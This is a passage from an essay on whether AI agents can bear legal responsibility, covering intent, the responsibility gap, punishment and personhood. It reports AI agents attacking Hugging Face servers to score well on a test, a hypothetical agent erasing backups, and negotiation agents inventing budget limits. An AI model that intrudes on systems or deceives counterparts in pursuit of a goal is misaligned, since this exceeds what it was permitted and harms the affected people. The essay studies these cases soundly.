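**Control.** Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that an agent has the control needed for responsibility only if it knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision and can choose between alternatives. One reason to deny that AI systems have this control is that people gave them their goals. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that responsibility stays with people unless a system can replace its objectives with ones independent of human input, which no existing system can do.

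But no human could meet that standard either. Hilbert compares developing AI to raising a child, and parents shape many of their children's goals. We still hold adults responsible for their actions, even if they never replaced the goals they grew up with. So the origin of a system's goals seems a poor reason to deny that it has control. A better reason would be that somebody was directing each step, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

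**Understanding.** A young child may push another child off a wall on purpose, but criminal law does not treat the child as guilty. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) explain that the defences of infancy and insanity reflect a general requirement that a defendant be capable of culpability. They consider the objection that AI systems cannot be culpable because they cannot deliberate and weigh reasons. The child could satisfy a definition of intent without having this capacity.

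The best reply is that some AI agents appear to understand moral reasons better than a young child. METR found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical. The legal scholar Ying Hu, whom Abbott and Sarch cite, would consider criminal liability for a robot that can make significant moral decisions, communicate them to people and act without immediate supervision. The agents arguably met all three conditions.

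However, a language model could write that an action is wrong just because people often write this in similar situations. Investigators could test whether moral reasons affect its behaviour by changing only those reasons. For example, they could tell an agent that the server it is about to disable belongs to a hospital. If the agent stops in many cases like this, even when it expects no penalty for continuing, it responds to moral reasons in a way that a court could observe. It would then be hard to deny that the agent has at least some of the capacity that the law requires.

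**Suitability for blame.** Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems are not conscious and have no interests or wellbeing. If so, a system cannot feel guilt or suffer from punishment, and blaming it seems pointless. One objection is that courts convict corporations, which are not conscious either.

In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace the people who act for entities such as corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment. An AI agent, by contrast, may have no such officeholder. If it has one, the law could deal with that person directly.

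This third condition gives the strongest support to the second premise, but it depends on the assumption that AI systems are not conscious. Causal models cannot test that assumption, because the formal definitions would give the same result for two systems with the same causal graph, beliefs and utilities, even if only one had experiences.

### The responsibility gap

If the system is not responsible, we normally look for a person who is. Matthias argues that there may not be one. Traditionally, the manufacturer is responsible if a machine does not work as specified, and the operator is responsible if it does. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, and so can control it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.

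In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns to gallop to save battery power, and then runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents chose the galloping. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not sufficiently control. He concludes that we must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face what he calls a *responsibility gap*. He does not claim that the robot itself fills the gap.

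Matthias's argument seems to require too much control. He dismisses statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run close to their best performance, because they do not guarantee that a particular lift will avoid mistakes. But negligence does not require predicting the particular accident. A manufacturer that lets a robot experiment with new ways of moving around children should foresee collisions, even if it never considers that the robot might gallop. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

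Hilbert denies that the gap exists for present systems. He identifies five stages at which people make deliberate choices: setting the objective, training the system, deploying it, using it and monitoring it. Each person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and what they could foresee. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer of a die chooses the probabilities, though not the result of each throw. If five sixes in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer can calculate that this will happen, on average, once in every 6⁵ = 7,776 sets of five throws, and can warn users or change the design.

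This works well for negligence but less well for intent. Hilbert cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the end, a good score on the test, and the agents chose the means. Anscombe's view therefore implies that the agents intended the intrusion, not that OpenAI did. Hilbert says liability requires only that people's deliberate choices made this *category* of harm foreseeable, which is closer to recklessness or negligence than to intent.

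A narrower gap therefore remains, because the level of fault can fall as we trace it from the system to people. An agent that erases a company's backups to save money directly intends to erase them, but its developer may have been merely negligent, or not at fault at all. Insurance or product liability can still compensate the company, but there may be no person who deserves as much blame as someone who erased the backups on purpose. Ordinary accidents can also leave nobody to blame, but they involve nothing that resembles a deliberate wrong.

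### Legal intent without a mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that requires intent might let the people who use them escape liability. To avoid questions about the machine's mind, they suggest that the law could either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. They would apply this objective standard even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

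Ayres and Balkin argue mainly that the law considers people's mental states partly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that someone accused of making online threats understood that the threats would frighten people. Without this rule, people might be afraid to say things that are legal. They argue that software has no such freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution.

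The people who use the software do have freedom to protect, though. An objective standard seems fair if they only have to pay damages. Ayres and Balkin apply theirs in detail to defamation and copyright, which mostly involve civil claims. It would be much harsher to imprison someone for carelessness when the crime normally requires purpose.

Presuming intent also removes the distinction between aims and side effects. An order is spoofing if it is placed with a plan to cancel it, but honest trading programs also foreseeably cancel orders when prices change, so under the presumption they could all count as spoofers. The blocking test can tell them apart. If no one could trade on the order, an honest program would have no reason to place it, but a spoofing program still would. A court could instead ask whether the bank took reasonable care to prevent spoofing, but the bank would still need to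 know which orders count as spoofing.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would give a system's apparent intentions legal effect without treating it as a person. They argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts already attribute it to corporations. In their framework, whether a system has legal status is a separate question from whether its conduct counts as intentional. The legal consequences always fall on people or companies. They propose five factors for courts to consider:

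- how independently the system acts;
- whether it pursues a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain; and
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is.

They tested the first two factors in a pair of experiments. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a web server with a login system, and introduced problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Inventing them looks like an intended means, because a buyer's agent that was certain of a low price would have no reason to invent a budget limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set up and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation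 of the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay see this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments.

The last three factors have little bearing on what a system was trying to do. The same program behaving in the same way could count as acting intentionally in a hospital but not in a warehouse. Gervais and Nay accept that a system's conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it may be one when a court is deciding who should pay. But if opacity counts in favour of intent, then the less we know about a system, the easier it is to call its conduct intentional. The causal definitions seem better for grading fault, because under them, missing evidence leaves us uncertain about the system's aims.

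### Punishment and personhood

In 2015, Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper, along with its purchases. Artists had given it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities eventually returned everything except the drugs. Abbott and Sarch use the case to ask whether the law should ever punish the software itself.

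Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known defender of criminal liability for AI, argues that an AI system that meets every external and internal element of an offence should be liable, as a corporation would be. The causal definitions of intent make his position more practical because they offer a way to establish the internal element. But a young child who intentionally pushes someone off a wall also meets both elements, and is not criminally liable because the child lacks the general capacity for guilt. Hallevy therefore has to show that AI systems have this capacity, or that the law can do without it.

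Abbott and Sarch focus on the cases where the argument for punishing an AI system is strongest. In these cases, the system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. Punishment would probably not deter other AI systems, because their designers do not make them sensitive to criminal penalties. It could still deter developers and owners, who would lose money if a court ordered the destruction of a valuable system. Official condemnation might also give victims some satisfaction.

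Punishing an AI system could harm its innocent owners and users, and could encourage people to think AI has rights. Abbott and Sarch conclude that such punishment is theoretically coherent but unjustified, because modest changes to the criminal law and broader civil liability could achieve much the same benefits. This seems right, since a fine would deter the developer more directly, and a dangerous system can be turned off without being convicted. OpenAI says it has turned off the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

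That case also shows that it would be hard to decide what to punish. Almost all the agents were copies of the same model, so punishing the model would also punish hundreds of copies that did not take part. Punishing only the copies that did would achieve little, because their runs are over and the developer can start new copies of the same model.

Legal personhood would not solve this problem. In 2017, the European Parliament recommended considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Gervais and Nay object that this status could let people shift blame to machines they still control, and that an AI system can turn itself into a "different" person. An AI agent could also follow the law without being a legal person or deserving blame for violations. *Law-Following AI* notes that the law protects animals by imposing duties on humans, and considers how to design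 AI agents that obey human laws.

Some practical effects of personhood may already be available. According to Gervais and Nay, the laws of several US states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Victims could sue such a company and collect whatever assets it had. But if the software had made all the decisions, there might be no human officer for a court to question or prosecute.
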